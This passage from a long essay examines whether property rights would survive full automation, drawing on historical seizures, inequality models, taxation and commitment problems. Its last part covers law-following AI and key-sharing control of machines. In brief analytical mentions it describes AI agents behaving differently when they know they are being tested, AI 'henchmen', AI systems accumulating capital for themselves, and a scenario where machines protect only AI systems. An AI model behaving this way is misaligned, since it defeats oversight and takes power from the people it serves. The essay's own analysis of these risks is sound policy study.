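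Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. Because countries with oil may differ from those without it in many other ways, Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data that went back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in some tests became more democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil's effect had changed during that period. Foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross found in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil had hindered democracy since about 1980. If they are right, oil harmed democracy only when the money went straight to the ruler. Anar Ahmadov combined the results of 29 studies in the same year and found a negative link between oil and democracy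 on average, though it varied a good deal between regions.

Most of this research measures democracy, but owners can be safe without a vote, as Kuwait's merchants were. Before oil, the ruler lived largely on their taxes. When he raised those taxes around 1910, several leading pearl merchants left for Bahrain with their boats and crews, and he had to coax them back. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) describes how, after oil made the ruler independent of them, the merchants gave up their claim to a share in government and became richer than ever on state contracts and protected trade.

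People who could no longer defend their wealth depended on the ruler's favour to keep it, and that favour can end quickly. In November 2017, the Saudi government locked hundreds of princes and businessmen in a luxury hotel in Riyadh. It later said that they had handed over assets worth more than $100 billion to settle accusations of corruption. Since 2024, Kuwait's government has stripped more than 40,000 people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. Citizenship in Kuwait brings state benefits and the right to own a house, so people who lose it can lose most of what they have.

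Norway has avoided all this. It had a constitution from 1814, parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913, long before it found its first big oilfield in 1969. The state takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits and puts its oil income into a fund now worth roughly $2 trillion, of which the government aims to spend about 3 per cent a year. This supports the view that a country should settle who controls a windfall before it arrives. But Norwegians also kept their jobs and went on paying taxes, so their government still needed them. Norway shows that institutions can survive sudden wealth, but nobody has tested whether they would survive it if the people also lost their leverage.

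### Would goodwill be enough?

World output is about $14,000 a person a year. Giving everyone $20,000 a year would take more than the world now produces, but only 0.14 per cent of the output of an economy a thousand times larger. A controller that cared about people even slightly could therefore afford to keep them all comfortable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to a version of this argument in a 2024 essay. Less than a billionth of the sun's light reaches the Earth, so a machine that captured the rest would lose almost nothing by letting that light through. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, was $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but Yudkowsky did not expect him to. The example shows that having little to lose by giving is not in itself a reason to give. Rich people and rich countries do give, though, and there is a good deal of evidence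 about how much.

In 2024 the main donor countries gave 0.33 per cent of their national income in foreign aid, according to the OECD. The share was about 0.5 per cent in the early 1960s, when those countries were much poorer. If a controller gave people 0.33 per cent of an economy a thousand times the size of today's, each person would get about $46,000 a year. If the economy were only ten times the size, each would get $460. The same share would therefore be plenty if the economy grew a thousandfold and the price of land and energy didn't rise with it.

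Donors give some of this aid in return for something. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent while it held one of the rotating seats on the United Nations Security Council. But some aid is very hard to explain except by goodwill. The American programme against AIDS, which began in 2003, has by the government's own estimate saved about 25 million lives, most of them in African countries that could do little for or against the United States. In 2025 a new administration cut foreign aid sharply and closed the agency that had delivered much of it, a decision in which the patients had no vote.

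Rich countries spend, on average, about 2 per cent of national income on people at home who are too sick or disabled to work, several times what they give to the billions of people in poorer countries. This may be because disabled citizens and their families can vote, or because voters care more about people who live near them. The spending totals are consistent with either explanation.

Brazil introduced electronic voting machines in the 1990s, and many poor people who had been spoiling their paper ballots by mistake began casting valid votes. Thomas Fujiwara found that states then raised the share of their budgets spent on health by roughly a third, and that fewer poorly educated mothers had underweight babies. The poor voters had lived in the same places all along, but their votes now counted. In the United States, the welfare reform of 1996 cut many legal immigrants off from food stamps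 and disability payments. These immigrants lived alongside citizens but couldn't vote, and cuts to their benefits made up nearly half of the savings Congress expected. Congress restored some of those benefits over the next two years, so goodwill, or pressure from sympathetic voters, did help them somewhat.

Leverage does not explain everything, because people without it do get help, sometimes a great deal. But they get less than people with leverage, and the giver can stop when its politics change. A controller in an automated economy might give much more than any government has, since it could afford to, but people would have no way to restore the payments if it stopped them.

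### Substitutes, allies and the limits of the comparison

Most of the seizures came after a substitute had appeared for what the owners supplied. Italian bankers replaced Jewish lenders, and convicts did the work that colonists in Tasmania might otherwise have wanted from Aboriginal people. Governments trained their own engineers before they took the mines. The loss then took from a few months in Russia to half a century in England. Owners could infer little about what was coming from a long quiet period. Jewish lenders, for example, had prospered for generations when Henry III made his demand in 1239.

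Those who kept their property usually had ties to people who still had power. Pensioners had votes and children, Kuwait's merchants had the ruler's friendship, and British landowners sat in the legislature. Many also held their wealth under the same rules as the powerful. This helped the Indian princes keep their palaces and some Native families in Michigan keep their farms, but it did not protect people whom a law could single out.

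Past cases differ from full automation in ways that make the future look worse. No group in the past became useless at every task at once. An expelled moneylender could work in another country, and a landlord's grandchild could become an engineer. The people who took the property also needed other people. Edward I needed his knights' taxes, and the United States needed settlers and soldiers to hold the land it took. Some group therefore always had leverage over the government and could use it on behalf of others, as Australian voters did in 1976. Under full automation, there might be no group with that leverage.

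The comparison makes the future look better in one respect. Henry III was short of money, and the settlers in Georgia wanted farms they could not otherwise afford. A controller of a vastly richer economy would have less use for any one person's property, unless it valued growth as much as those settlers valued land.

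## How would enforcement decide who holds wealth and power?

Suppose machines protected every property title perfectly. Nobody could steal the shareholder's 1,000 shares, no government would cancel them, and her dividend would arrive every year. Trammell and Patel work out who would end up rich in such a world, starting from a mechanism that has so far limited fortunes and that automation would remove.

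### If every title were honoured

Equipment has always needed people to use it, and a carpenter has little use for a third hammer. So when rich people save more and buy more equipment, each extra piece earns less than the last, while workers produce more and their wages rise. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. They can charge a lot for water, but if they dig so many new oases that the desert becomes a swamp, the price falls so far that together they earn less than before. Trammell and Patel think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued in 2013 that saving by the rich tends to widen inequality without limit. Among other evidence, they cite a review of 77 studies which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in America.

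Once a robot can do the whole of a worker's job, owners can add robots without hiring anyone, and workers' share of output falls towards zero for as long as owners keep building. Suppose an economy has 100 robots and 100 workers, each producing $50,000 a year, so workers produce half of the total. If owners build 9,800 more robots that are as productive as the first 100, the workers' share falls to 1 per cent, even though they produce as much as before.

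Income then depends almost entirely on wealth, which is much less equal than income is now. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If everyone held the same mix of capital, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as wages disappeared.

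Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise further, because poorer people own few of the assets that help make chips or robots. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and the poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the public shares that American households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. From these figures Trammell and Patel estimate a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for public shares, though nobody seems to have measured it directly. Even if everyone then saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return, they think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

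But the rich save a larger proportion of their income and earn higher returns, since they can invest in private firms that are closed to small investors. Such firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Suppose the shareholder earns 10 per cent a year on her wealth and reinvests a quarter of that return, while a billionaire earns 12 per cent and reinvests nine-tenths. Her wealth grows by 2.5 per cent a year and his by 10.8 per cent. After 50 years her wealth has multiplied by 3.4 and his by about 169, so the ratio of his wealth to hers has grown almost fiftyfold. Under full automation, his extra capital would not push down returns or push up wages, as it would today.

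Fortunes have also shrunk because heirs spent them and new entrepreneurs overtook them. In an automated economy, the entrepreneurs would be machines that somebody already owned, and an heir who spent his inheritance could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would go to people who start out rich, save the most, bind their heirs to do the same, and take close to the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run (given by a formula called the Kelly rule).

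### What other economists and bloggers replied

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share could rise a long way without reaching 100 per cent. Savers pay for another machine only if it earns enough to cover its yearly loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year because newer models are better, and savers want 3 per cent, a machine must earn 33 per cent a year. The stock of machines keeps growing only if another machine would still earn that much, however many already exist. If the return drops below 33 per cent, saving only replaces what wears out, and labour might keep a fifth or a third of all income.

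The point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks. Hardware loses value quickly when the same money will soon buy a better machine, so new savings also buy more. Returns might also fall because land or energy ran short, but then the owners of land and energy would receive the extra income. Albrecht's argument therefore matters most for the decades when people still do some of the work. Once machines can do every job for less than a person needs to live on, the exact size of labour's share hardly matters to someone looking for paid work.

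Scott Alexander raised other doubts in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, a reply to an earlier essay with a similar conclusion. Heirs divide fortunes, and new technology might let a rich man have thousands of children. With about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, most people might live on worlds where they never met anyone much richer than themselves. He added that the widest gaps might be between generations. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would end the year with $25 million, and people born later would never catch up.

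None of this would stop some fortunes from growing without limit, as Alexander accepted for heirs. He put more weight on voters, who might tolerate billionaires while the economy needs them but not "immortal unemployed plutocrats", and he thought it pretty likely that governments would tax such plutocrats. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he called a future controlled by a few oligarchs a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and plenty for everyone. How likely that future is depends a good deal on whether governments could collect the tax.

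### A tax needs enforcement too

To tax a fortune, a government has to find it, work out what it is worth and take part of it if the owner refuses to pay. A court has to do much the same to a company that withholds a shareholder's dividend. So a state that could protect a trillion-dollar fortune from every thief and foreign army could almost certainly tax it too. If it didn't, the reason would be political. The owners might control the state, or the state might have promised not to tax them.

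A state might instead be unable to tax the largest owners, because they could hide their property, move it abroad or guard it with machines of their own. The shareholder, unlike those owners, would still need the state's protection. But a government that can't make a company pay its taxes probably can't make it pay her dividend either. Small holdings would therefore probably be secure alongside untaxed large ones only if the state were strong enough to tax the large owners and chose not to.

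Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get easier under full automation, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to encourage hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. As an easy precaution, Alexander suggested that governments could check whether companies' written instructions tell their AI systems to obey the company or the government if the two conflict. Those instructions could determine whether a tax gets collected at all, since the same systems might keep the company's accounts and guard its factories.

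Investors can also move their capital to another country. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she puts all her new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that if capital earns 5 per cent a year, she will have twice as much in the lower-tax country as in the other after about a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes a year at most. Robot factories wouldn't need a skilled local population, so investors could build them almost anywhere, perhaps even on the open sea or in space, where no country has jurisdiction.

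Governments can sometimes force tax havens to cooperate. The United States used a 2010 law to get Swiss banks to report their American customers by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments from America. The threat worked because Switzerland depended more on the American economy than the reverse. Trammell and Patel warn that under full automation, the country that attracted the most capital might soon have a larger economy than all the others combined. Even a tax haven could then become the world's strongest military power and threaten anyone who tried to punish it. They hope that AI will help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, but they call this hope tenuous.

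Even a worldwide tax would lower wages, as Albrecht points out. If savers insist on 4 per cent after tax and the tax takes half, a machine has to earn 8 per cent before anyone will build it. Owners therefore build fewer machines, workers have less equipment, and wages fall until workers have in effect paid much of the tax. This is a good reason to be careful while most people still live on wages. Once there are no wages left to fall, the drawback of the tax is slower growth, which Trammell and Patel think is worth accepting if one wants to limit inequality.

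What a government taxes also matters. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare a dozen or so proposals in one model. They assume AI software can spread to all available hardware almost at once, which makes hardware the scarce resource. In the long run, nearly all income in the model comes from chips, robots and other physical capital, and almost none from AI software. A tax on the use of AI models might therefore raise money for a few years and then bring in little. A tax on hardware would keep raising money, but owners could hide their machines, understate their value or move them. Growiec and colleagues see an advantage in selling permits for new chips and robots and letting companies use these machines only in closely monitored zones. The state would collect its money before the machines were built and would know where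 they were afterwards.

### Four ways to protect property

Taxes are only one reason that property titles might not all be safe in the future. The machines might also protect some people and not others. The outcomes fall roughly into four kinds.

| Whom the machines protect | Who has the income | Who has command |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Owners, and increasingly those who save most | Large owners, through the firms they control |
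| Everyone, subject to tax | Owners, and everyone who shares in the tax | Whoever sets the tax, together with large owners |
| Only the controller's allies | The controller and its allies | The controller |
| Only AI systems | AI systems, and any people they choose to support | AI systems |

In the first outcome, somebody still directs the guards but never uses them to take anything. Critics of Trammell and Patel found that restraint hard to believe. People could keep their property in this outcome and still end up poor compared with machines. Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy, like the one Zvi expects, in which AI systems respect people's property titles but come to own nearly all the capital. Inequality among people may then fall, but no human owner, however rich, would have much influence.

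A tax can spread income widely while leaving power concentrated. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, the same narrow group would still own the machines even if the state took all the income from capital and divided it equally. They expect such owners to lobby for payments to the public to grow more slowly than the economy. This is why Trammell and Patel prefer to redistribute capital itself. They write that keeping power widely spread is presumably the main reason to have private property at all in an automated economy, since otherwise the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds.

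The taxed outcome could easily turn into the one that protects only allies, because a system that can collect 40 per cent from everybody can also collect 100 per cent from an opponent. The controller could keep the courts, the registry and the stock exchange, and to anyone in favour all property would still appear safe. Even if the allies were numerous, such as all the citizens of one country or all the shareholders of one company, they would hold their wealth by the ruler's favour, as Kuwait's merchants did.

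If the machines protect only AI systems, the other arrangements stop mattering. Growiec and colleagues note that AI systems could then set people's incomes at any level, possibly zero, and that redistribution policies would become irrelevant. Their whole analysis of taxes assumes this doesn't happen.

### Which assets could an owner hold on to?

Some of a person's property would probably be better protected than the rest. Most assets in an automated economy would have an operator who runs them from day to day, and who would often not be the owner. The security of an owner's property depends on what she could do if the operator stopped obeying her.

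Land is the easiest kind of property to find and the hardest to move. Everyone can see which company has put solar panels on a rented field, but if that company stops paying rent, the owner still needs somebody to evict it. Land also earns little for now. Trammell and Patel put the income from all natural resources at about 5 per cent of the world total, and point out that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect nearly all income to come from natural resources eventually, once robot factories and solar panels have filled the world. Land would then be worth far more to its owner and to anyone who could seize it.

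A shareholder has no physical asset to guard. She can vote, sue or sell, and all three depend on the registry and the courts. Voting gives her little control even when everyone obeys the law. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 per cent of Meta but has about 60 per cent of the votes, because some of his shares carry ten votes each. The other shareholders get most of the income but have almost no control over the company.

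Whoever can send orders to chips and robots may control them from far away. In 2022 Russian soldiers took nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that someone had locked the machines remotely, so nobody could use them when they reached Chechnya. The lock protected the owner because the owner's side controlled it. If the manufacturer controlled it instead, a farmer could lose the use of a robot in her own barn overnight. She could try to keep the robot off the network, but then it would get no updates or repairs.

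Whoever makes replacement chips can also limit what a country gains by seizing a data centre, because they can refuse to supply new chips without sending anyone to take the old ones back. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value a year. At that rate, seized chips would keep only 17 per cent of their original value after five years.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone with access to them can copy them. In 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta could still use the model but could no longer exclude others from using it. No court order can reliably recover every copy. At most, an owner can prevent large-scale use of the weights by controlling the hardware they run on.

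It may not even be clear who the owner is. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines a program that prepares tax returns, collects fees and pays for its own servers after all record of its owner has disappeared. If the authorities can't find anyone to tax, the program can charge less than its competitors, which gives people a reason to build programs that nobody seems to own. Fagan would generally give ownership of such a program, if it ran on a large provider's servers, to whoever first gained decrypted access and took charge of it, and would offer them a bounty if doing so cost too much. This might bring the program back into the tax system, but because ownership would follow control, the party best at breaking into other people's software would win most often.

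Claims in space would be the hardest to enforce. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there, although a 2015 American law lets citizens own materials they extract. *On Owning Galaxies* mocks the belief that people will soon be able to exchange OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. A claim to a moon or galaxy would have value only if the first machines to arrive followed a registry on Earth. Enforcing it from Earth could also be slow, since a signal takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the sun, and a reply takes just as long.

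The rules for such claims would also affect who held power on Earth. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, published one in which some people buy up others' galaxies and the rest form a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by the standards of 2026. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the wealthy gain control in this scenario only because owners can trade their claims for assets on Earth. Governments could ban such trades, but they would also have to enforce the ban, since a poor owner and a rich buyer might both want to evade it.

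### What could people enforce abroad?

Most people live in countries that build neither advanced AI nor the chips it runs on. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years by combining cheap labour with imported equipment. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end under full automation, so that countries' relative wealth would roughly match how much capital each had at the start. In the podcast conversation with Imas and Patel, Trammell therefore said that poor countries should invest in AI's supply chain now, perhaps through a state fund or by helping their citizens buy shares. If returns were high enough, even small savings would grow substantially. Patel guessed that Nigeria owned little of Anthropic or of the Korean chip maker SK Hynix.

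A Nigerian with 1,000 shares in an American company would be in a weaker position than an American with the same shares. She couldn't vote in the United States, whose police and courts protect the shares, and her own government couldn't force the United States to honor them. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's money. Nobody disputed that Russia owned the money, but even with thousands of nuclear weapons, Russia couldn't make the banks release it. It could, however, block Western investors from taking their own money out of Russia.

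Other countries could use the same kind of threat if foreigners had enough to lose there. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf because energy is plentiful. A host government could seize one and inflict a loss on the operator, but it might not be able to run it, since the operator could erase the model weights, lock the chips and refuse to send new ones. Minerals would give a country more lasting leverage, but foreigners already own about half of South Africa's natural resources, according to a figure Trammell and Patel take from Piketty.

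Growiec and colleagues observe that when robots do all the work in a country, inequality at home is the same whether foreigners or AI systems own the robots, because the income goes elsewhere in both cases. If the owners are foreigners, the country is therefore in much the same position that all of humanity might be in later. Its people could tax the robots as long as their state could use more force on its own soil than the owners could.

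### How a yearly risk of seizure adds up

None of the four outcomes has to last, and a modest yearly risk of moving to a worse one can outweigh spectacular growth. Suppose wealth grows by 20 per cent a year, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody seizes all of it for good. Its expected value is multiplied each year by

0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08,

so it grows by 8 per cent a year. After 50 years a dollar has an expected value of about $47, which looks like an excellent investment. But the chance of still holding it is

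0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about half of 1 per cent. If 1,000 people each started with a million dollars and faced this risk separately, more than half would have nothing after seven years. After 50 years about five would be left, with roughly $9 billion each. The average would be about $47 million a person, which nobody would actually have.

Trammell and Patel's forecast that the biggest savers come out ahead might still hold among the survivors, but luck or friendship with the controller would decide who survived. The risk also changes how much the owner should invest. If she could keep part of her wealth in a completely safe place that earned nothing, the Kelly rule would have her put only 40 per cent into the risky investment each year. Her wealth would then grow by about 1.8 per cent a year in the long run, instead of 20. If the controller could reach everything she had, she would have nowhere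 safe to keep the other 60 per cent.

Spreading property over several countries would make it much safer if each country decided independently whether to seize it. Suppose an owner kept half her property in each of two countries, each with a 10 per cent chance of seizing it in any year, and divided whatever was left equally between them after each year. She would lose everything only if both countries seized her property in the same year, a chance of 1 per cent. Her chance of still owning something after 50 years would be about 60 per cent, compared with half of 1 per cent if she kept everything in one country. But if the same AI systems enforced property rights in both countries, or the two governments acted together, her chance would fall back towards half of 1 per cent.

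### Losing a share without any seizure

The AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that landowners kept their land during the Industrial Revolution but lost control of the economy. He thinks today's owners would find it hard to do better, because most of the growth would come from a few new firms. People would have to invest in those firms early, and even now it is hard to buy a share of every start-up. Patel makes a similar point about the Rockefellers, whose heirs might have been trillionaires by now if their fortune had kept pace with the economy, but there were no index funds to help them do that.

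Owners also have limited power over managers. A manager knows what is happening inside the company, while an investor with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to find out. Millidge thinks investors can usually prevent only the worst abuses, and that managers' advantage would grow if they were AI systems that thought faster and understood the business better than any investor could. Such managers might never have to break the law to keep profits from shareholders, since directors can decline to pay a dividend. Patel noted that Zuckerberg could turn his wealth in Meta into dividends and spend it, but prefers to have the company build more data centres. If every company behaved like this, a shareholder could securely own a growing fortune and still receive no income from it unless she sold.

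Millidge's most general argument is that owners would gradually lose their share of wealth to AI systems that worked for themselves. To keep all the gains, owners would have to charge each system exactly what capital was worth to it. They couldn't know this amount, particularly in new industries, so the systems would keep a little of what they produced and invest it. If owners lose 1 per cent of their share in each round of investment, after n rounds they have 0.99ⁿ of their original share, which is half after 69 rounds and about a tenth after 229. Faster growth would shorten the rounds and so speed up the loss. Millidge thinks the real loss per round is much larger than 1 per cent, because he estimates that existing owners probably get less than half of the value that new industries create.

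The best reply is that the argument assumes AI systems that work for themselves. If each person had capable, loyal AI agents, they could find the new investments, watch the managers and bargain for her. It would be as if an eighteenth-century lord who owned a tenth of the land also had a tenth of all industrialists and workers devoted to making him richer. No wealth would then pass from people to machines. Trammell also thinks it is easier to invest in the whole economy than many people fear. He told Patel that private companies make up well under 20 per cent of the total market value of American firms, excluding tiny ones, and that AI might make it cheaper for them to sell shares to the public.

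This answers much of Millidge's case, but only if the agents are loyal to the people who rely on them. An agent the shareholder rents from a company might favour that company's investments. The managers she wanted to watch would also have agents, probably better ones.

Consumption would also reduce people's share of wealth, even if their AI agents were loyal. Suppose an AI system reinvests everything it earns and its wealth grows by 20 per cent a year, while a person with equally good agents spends a twentieth of her returns, so her wealth grows by 19 per cent. Her wealth relative to the AI system's would halve in about 83 years. She would be enormously richer than when she started, if growth could last that long, but she would have less influence over what the economy did, and therefore less power to object if the others stopped honouring her shares.

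## Can security be arranged before people lose their leverage?

In 2026 most people still have leverage. Governments need their taxes, and AI companies need investors, electricians, building permits and customers. People could use this leverage to get a promise that their property will be safe later. But this raises what economists call a commitment problem, because whoever makes the promise would have to keep it after people could no longer punish a breach.

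Irish Catholics faced this question in 1691, when an army that had fought for the deposed king James II still held Limerick. William III's generals wanted to finish the war, so they offered terms. Catholics could keep the religious freedom they had under Charles II, and the defenders could keep their estates if they swore allegiance. The army surrendered, and about 14,000 of its soldiers sailed to France. Ireland's Protestant Parliament then ratified only part of the treaty.

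Courts upheld most of the estates the treaty covered. But a law of 1704 stopped Catholics from buying land and divided a Catholic's estate among all his sons unless the eldest became a Protestant. Catholics owned about 22 per cent of Irish land in 1688, 14 per cent in 1703 and perhaps 5 per cent in the 1770s. Confiscations from people the treaty didn't cover explain most of the drop before 1703, and conversions explain part of the drop after it.

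### England after 1688

English property owners did much better in the same years. The Stuart kings had forced rich subjects to lend them money, sold monopolies and dismissed inconvenient judges. In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying his bankers. After the revolution of 1688 the king could not raise taxes without Parliament, which also began to check how he spent the money. A law of 1701 ended the crown's power to dismiss judges at will.

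North and Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that these changes let the government commit credibly to respecting property. Their evidence is that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent by the late 1730s. Lenders would hardly have lent more at lower rates unless they expected to be repaid. The king gained too, because he could pay for a long war against France.

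PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* summarises the central idea, that the same rule has different effects depending on whether a ruler can easily revise it. The king of England couldn't easily revise the rules, mostly because others had leverage over him. Parliament had removed two kings in 40 years and could remove another. He also needed Parliament to vote him money, and lenders could refuse him the next loan. A king with his own income and a loyal army of machines would have faced none of these dangers.

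David Stasavage argues in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* that giving several bodies a veto can make promises more credible, depending on the interests and coalitions behind those vetoes. Many of the English government's creditors supported the Whig party, so they had allies in Parliament who would block a default. Irish Catholics had no such allies. In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Gary Cox considers whether the settlement changed English politics or merely summed up changes that had already happened. If it mostly recorded a shift in power, copying its rules without that shift would achieve little.

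### Why elites extended the vote

During the nineteenth century, rich men who controlled parliaments gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain this as a solution to a commitment problem. When revolution threatens, the rich can promise the poor money, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the threat passes. The vote lets the poor set future taxes themselves.

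Suppose the rich can transfer at most 10 a year, the poor have a discount factor of 0.95, and a revolution would be worth 100 to them. Let q be the chance, in any later year, that they can threaten another one. If the rich pay now and afterwards only when threatened, their promise is worth

10 + 0.95q × 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 10 + 190q.

When threats are frequent (q = 0.8), the promise is worth 162, which is enough to prevent a revolution. When they are rare (q = 0.1), it is worth only 29, so the rich need to extend the vote, which brings 10 every year and is worth 200. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, whose workers were well organised, could redistribute income without becoming a full democracy.

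Full automation would reduce q to zero. A promise would then be worth 10, just the first payment. The vote would still be worth 200, but only if nobody took it away or ignored it. With a 10 per cent chance each year that the vote stops working for good, it is worth

10 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 69,

which is less than the revolution. In a later model, Acemoglu and Robinson let the rich stage coups, and democracy survives only if a coup would cost them too much. People without leverage could not impose that cost.

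Historians and economists still disagree about the causes of reform. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in 2014 that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions elsewhere, which supports the threat theory. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many in the British elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians would then spend less on favours and more on public services, such as clean water. This explanation doesn't depend on a threat of revolution, but it applies only where the elite benefits from those services.

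### Machines that refuse illegal orders

In both cases, people with leverage stopped the powerful from going back on the bargain. Machines might do this instead. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. A shorter piece by the same team in Lawfare proposes requiring this of AI used in high-stakes government work, starting with constitutional and criminal law.

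O'Keefe and colleagues contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their boss into trouble. A human official has his own reasons to refuse to commit a crime, including the fear of prison. They imagine a prison warden who punishes a rude prisoner by secretly stopping his medicine, which damages his eyesight. In America, the prisoner can usually sue a human warden. If the warden is an AI system, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the system isn't legally a person and the state may be immune.

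Lawsuits also restrain governments less than they restrain companies. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, list reasons such as legal immunity, pardons and the fact that states often pay damages for their officials. The more than 40 scholars at the workshop disagreed about whether liability would be enough to control private companies, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

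Law-following machines would protect the shareholder in place of the clerks and police officers who might have refused to rob her. A registry machine would not delete her name without a valid legal order, and police machines would not arrest the judge who ruled in her favour. She would not have to threaten anyone to get this protection. The machines could also protect her vote by refusing to serve a president who had lost an election.

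A legislature would have to require all this, and the government would have to accept limits on its own machines. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest ways to enforce the requirement. Law-following agents could refuse to deal with uncertified agents, and manufacturers could design chips that run only certified ones. Congress could require the government to use those chips.

The machines might still break the law. Developers do not yet know how to make AI systems obey any set of rules reliably, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that the behaviour of trained systems, unlike that of ordinary code, cannot be reduced to fixed rules. AI systems are getting better at understanding law, and the workshop report says an OpenAI model earned several A+ grades in law school exams in 2025. But a system that understands the law may not obey it, and Kolt notes that AI agents often recognise when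 someone is testing them and behave differently.

An obedient machine still needs a rule for whose interpretation of the law to follow. The American president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, so a machine that deferred to him might carry out a seizure because he had declared it legal. If machines deferred to any federal judge, one judge could change the behaviour of all of them in a day. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes over interpretation to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. They also consider having machines predict what a court would decide, but the prediction would have to exclude any chance of bribing the court.

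A seizure can also be legal. The American Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and amending the Constitution normally requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But the British Parliament could cancel the shareholder's shares by an ordinary majority. Law-following machines would carry out the cancellation in either country once legislators had followed the right procedure. As AI systems take over more legislative drafting, they could also help write the laws they are supposed to obey, which Kolt calls "dizzyingly circular".

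Even if machines are built to refuse illegal orders, somebody will be able to retrain them. An operator who can make any change can remove the refusal before giving the order. But if the machines accept no changes, people can't correct one that has misunderstood the law or learned the wrong goals. A compromise would be to build machines that accept changes only through a legal procedure and can check that everyone involved has followed it. Shareholders' security would then depend more on that procedure than on the text of property law.

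In early 2026 developers had only begun to address this. Kolt reports that the document Anthropic published in January to guide its Claude models did not list obeying the law among its "hard constraints". In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that one could in principle require every model's constitution to begin with a section that overrides the rest. Kolt suggests that this section could include a requirement to obey the law.

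### Dividing command over the machines

Several bodies could share the power to change the instructions that police and military machines follow. For example, the president, the legislature, the supreme court, the state governors and an elected inspector could each hold a cryptographic key, and the machines would accept new instructions only when three of the five sign. A president who wanted to use the machines to confiscate his opponents' shares would need two of the others to agree.

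Suppose each key-holder has a 10 per cent chance in any year of agreeing to an unlawful seizure, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five agree is then about 0.9 per cent a year, or 35 per cent over 50 years. Requiring all five signatures cuts the 50-year risk to about 0.05 per cent. But if each key-holder signs a lawful order 95 per cent of the time, all five will sign it only 77 per cent of the time. If court judgments needed all five signatures, the machines would fail to enforce nearly a quarter of them. The signature requirement would therefore work better for changes to the machines' rules than for everyday enforcement.

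These numbers also depend on the key-holders being independent. If one party chose all five, the yearly risk could be close to 10 per cent. A president would first have to give up sole command, and generals would object that several signatures take too long in a war. American nuclear missiles already need more than one officer to launch them. That rule protects the country from a rogue officer but not from a rogue president, because the president alone can give the order.

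Countries could also divide the machines. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), want data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain to be spread across democratic countries, and many parties to have access to the most advanced AI. They think agreements to share power will be feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to speed up research enormously. Before then, nobody can be sure who will come out ahead, so rivals may agree to share power that the eventual winner would later refuse to give up.

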